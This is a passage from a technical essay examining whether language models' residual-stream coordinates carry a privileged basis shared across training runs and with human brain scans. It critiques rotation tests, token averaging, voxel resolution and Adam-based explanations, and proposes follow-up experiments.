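It does not rule out a weak one. McCann attributes the drop from 32 to 29.6 to searching for the best reordering, which would bring even a random rotation closer, but gives no simulated figure for comparison. A rough calculation gives an expected distance of about 29.9 for a random rotation, or 29.7 if the search may also flip signs. The reported value is slightly lower than both. The difference might come from slightly shared axes, or from details of the fit or the search. Simulating random rotations with McCann's code would help settle this.

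De Varda and colleagues' effect could easily fit into so small a difference. Imagine two models with 512 uncorrelated units each, where 20 units have a partner in the other model with a correlation of 0.5 and the rest are random mixtures. The average best match would be about 0.158 in the native basis and 0.144 after a random rotation. That is a gap of 0.014, the same as the average gap between Pythia seeds at the end of training. But the distance to the closest reordering would fall only from about 29.9 to 29.65, and the distance from the identity would hardly change. (Real units are correlated, which is one reason their matches are higher in both bases.)

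The two results are therefore compatible. A random rotation is a good first approximation when matching a single coordinate in one Pythia run to its counterpart in another, but the native axes can still agree slightly more than that approximation predicts when averaged over all coordinates. The studies also weight the data differently, because a Procrustes fit depends most on directions with large variance, while the rotation test counts every target unit equally.

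### What a gap of 0.02 licenses

A correlation of 0.27 corresponds to about 7 per cent of a unit's variance, and one of 0.25 to about 6 per cent. In the native basis, a typical unit's best partner therefore explains about one percentage point more of its variance than in a random basis.

All 12 pairs differ in the same direction, which is good evidence that the gap is real. The test de Varda and colleagues used gives p = 0.0005, the smallest value possible with 12 pairs. But this slightly overstates the evidence, because every pair includes Pythia-160M and the pairs are therefore not independent. For the same reason, the comparison doesn't directly test whether other models' axes match each other, such as GPT-2's and Llama's.

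An average also doesn't show which coordinates are responsible. It would rise by 0.021 if every unit matched better by 0.021, or if 5 per cent of the units matched better by 0.42 and the rest didn't improve. A small set of coordinates would deserve close study if the improvement were concentrated in them, but hardly any would if it were spread evenly. The distribution of gaps across units would help to distinguish the two cases.

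The result justifies concluding that a stream coordinate can be more informative than a random direction, but not that any particular coordinate has a meaning or will recur in another model. Suppose an analyst finds that coordinate 300 responds to plural nouns. Because the analyst chose it from hundreds or thousands of coordinates, it should be compared with the best of an equal number of random directions, using new text. To claim that the coordinate recurs, the analyst would also need to find a matching one in another training run.

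The gap doesn't change the symmetry argument either, because a rotated copy of a finished model would still compute the same function, even though it would no longer match other models along its native axes.

### Averaging over tokens

De Varda and colleagues averaged the stream over the tokens in each sentence before comparing anything. Averaging can't create a preference for the native axes by itself, because rotating an average gives the same result as averaging rotated vectors. But it affects which kinds of tuning the test can detect. In a sentence of 12 tokens, a coordinate that reaches 12 on one token and is zero on the rest has the same average as one that stays at 1 throughout.

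Averaging favours properties that persist through a sentence, such as its topic or style, over responses to individual words. It also brings the distribution of each coordinate's values closer to a bell curve, which can hide the rare, large responses that distinguish an axis from a random mixture. The gap could therefore be larger or smaller for single tokens. Many interpretability researchers study coordinates one token at a time, so 0.02 isn't a reliable estimate of the effect in their data.

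The choice of tokens also matters. De Varda and colleagues left out the first token, and the last one if it was punctuation or a special token, because in most models these had vectors far longer than the others and inflated the results. These long vectors are probably the massive activations described earlier. Guda uses "privileged basis" for coordinates whose statistics differ from the rest, which would include a coordinate with a large constant value. Such a coordinate would not be evidence that models share their tuning, so leaving these tokens out makes the test stricter.

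### What the language voxels can show

The voxels measured 2.1 by 2.1 by 4 millimetres, three times the volume of those in the photograph experiments. At the same assumed density, each contained roughly 350,000 to 880,000 neurons, and the researchers also smoothed the images across neighbouring voxels. The objection that voxels hide the axes of individual neurons is therefore stronger here.

De Varda and colleagues rotated the language models but not the voxels. The brain data can therefore show that a model's native axes are special relative to an outside target, but not that the voxels' axes are special, let alone those of neurons. The brain is still a valuable target because Pythia and GPT-2 might share quirks from being trained on similar text with similar algorithms, and a human brain was not trained that way.

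Noise in the scans explains only part of why the correlations are so low. Even for the 273 most reliable voxels in each person, responses to the same sentences correlated across sessions at 0.089 in one experiment and 0.131 in the other. With three sessions averaged, a perfect predictor could reach correlations of about 0.48 and 0.56. The native axes reached 0.065 and 0.071, so a single model unit captures little of even the repeatable part of a voxel's response.

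Several voxels can also share a model unit as their partner. If one unit tracked something that affects the whole language network, such as how difficult a sentence is to read, it could match many voxels. The lower match after rotation might then come from a few widely shared signals rather than from many separate correspondences.

The study included only nine people, five of whom took part in both experiments. The statistical tests treat the models as the sample, so they indicate whether the result would hold for other models, not for other readers. The second experiment's result also became marginal when de Varda and colleagues stopped counting negative correlations as matches. They trace this to the largest GPT-2, where all the units in the later layers vary together with the same sign. A native axis there can match only voxels that vary in one direction, while rotated axes can have either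 sign, which puts the native basis at a disadvantage. Their explanation is reasonable, but the result still depends on the scoring rule.

### Adam and inherited tuning

Yamins and Nayebi's explanation for shared axes relies on elementwise nonlinearities, as does that of Srivastava and colleagues, so neither applies directly to the residual stream.

De Varda and colleagues suggest two causes that might work together. One is Adam, to which Oskin also attributes the stream's privileged basis. The experiments with other optimizers showed that Adam can treat the native axes differently from their rotations during training. But this doesn't explain why the same tuning would recur along those axes across runs, since Adam could produce a few unusual coordinates in each run that respond to different things each time.

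The second cause would fill that gap. Each stream coordinate receives a weighted sum of the MLP neurons' outputs. Suppose 100 MLP neurons vary independently and by the same amount, and one has a weight of 1 on a coordinate while the other 99 have weights of 0.05. The first neuron then supplies about 80 per cent of the variance that the block adds to that coordinate, so the coordinate's tuning comes mostly from that neuron. If MLP neurons converge across models because of their nonlinearity, the stream coordinates they dominate would converge too.

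The least certain part of this explanation is whether Adam concentrates the output weights in this way. On its first step, Adam changes every weight by about the same amount, which seems more likely to spread a neuron's influence over many coordinates, though the result could differ over a whole training run. De Varda and colleagues propose testing whether privileged MLP neurons drive the privileged stream coordinates. One could start by checking whether the coordinates that best match those in other models receive input from unusually few MLP neurons.

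A more direct test would train pairs of models with OrthoAdam, which applies Adam's rule in randomly rotated axes, and repeat the rotation test. The gap should disappear if Adam's use of the native axes causes it. The models would also need a single normalisation gain for all coordinates, since separate gains can privilege the native axes even with OrthoAdam.

### Why language might differ from the senses

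De Varda and colleagues note that the native basis is much closer to the best rotation in the sensory cortices and convolutional networks that Khosla and colleagues studied than in language models. They conjecture that the difference may come from language itself. A language model has to represent word endings, grammar, meaning and the wider discourse in the same vector. Giving each property its own axis would reduce interference but use up a limited number of dimensions, so the result might be a compromise. They point out that the human language network also seems to mix its functions, since the same regions respond to both word meaning and syntax. Sensory systems and language might therefore lie at different points on a range from specialised to mixed coding.

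However, the convolutional networks also had ReLU units, while the language results come from the residual stream, which has no elementwise nonlinearity. That difference alone could explain why the native basis is closer to the best one in vision. Running the same test on MLP neurons in language models and on the residual streams of vision transformers would separate the two explanations. If language is responsible, the MLP neurons should also fall well short of the best rotation, while the vision streams should come close to it. If the nonlinearity is responsible, the reverse should hold.

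Robinson and Bonner's results for vision transformers give some reason to doubt that the nonlinearity is the whole explanation. But they did not measure agreement between models, so the missing test is still needed. The corresponding test for the brain would rotate one person's language voxels against another's, and do the same for visual cortex with voxels of the same size and reliability.
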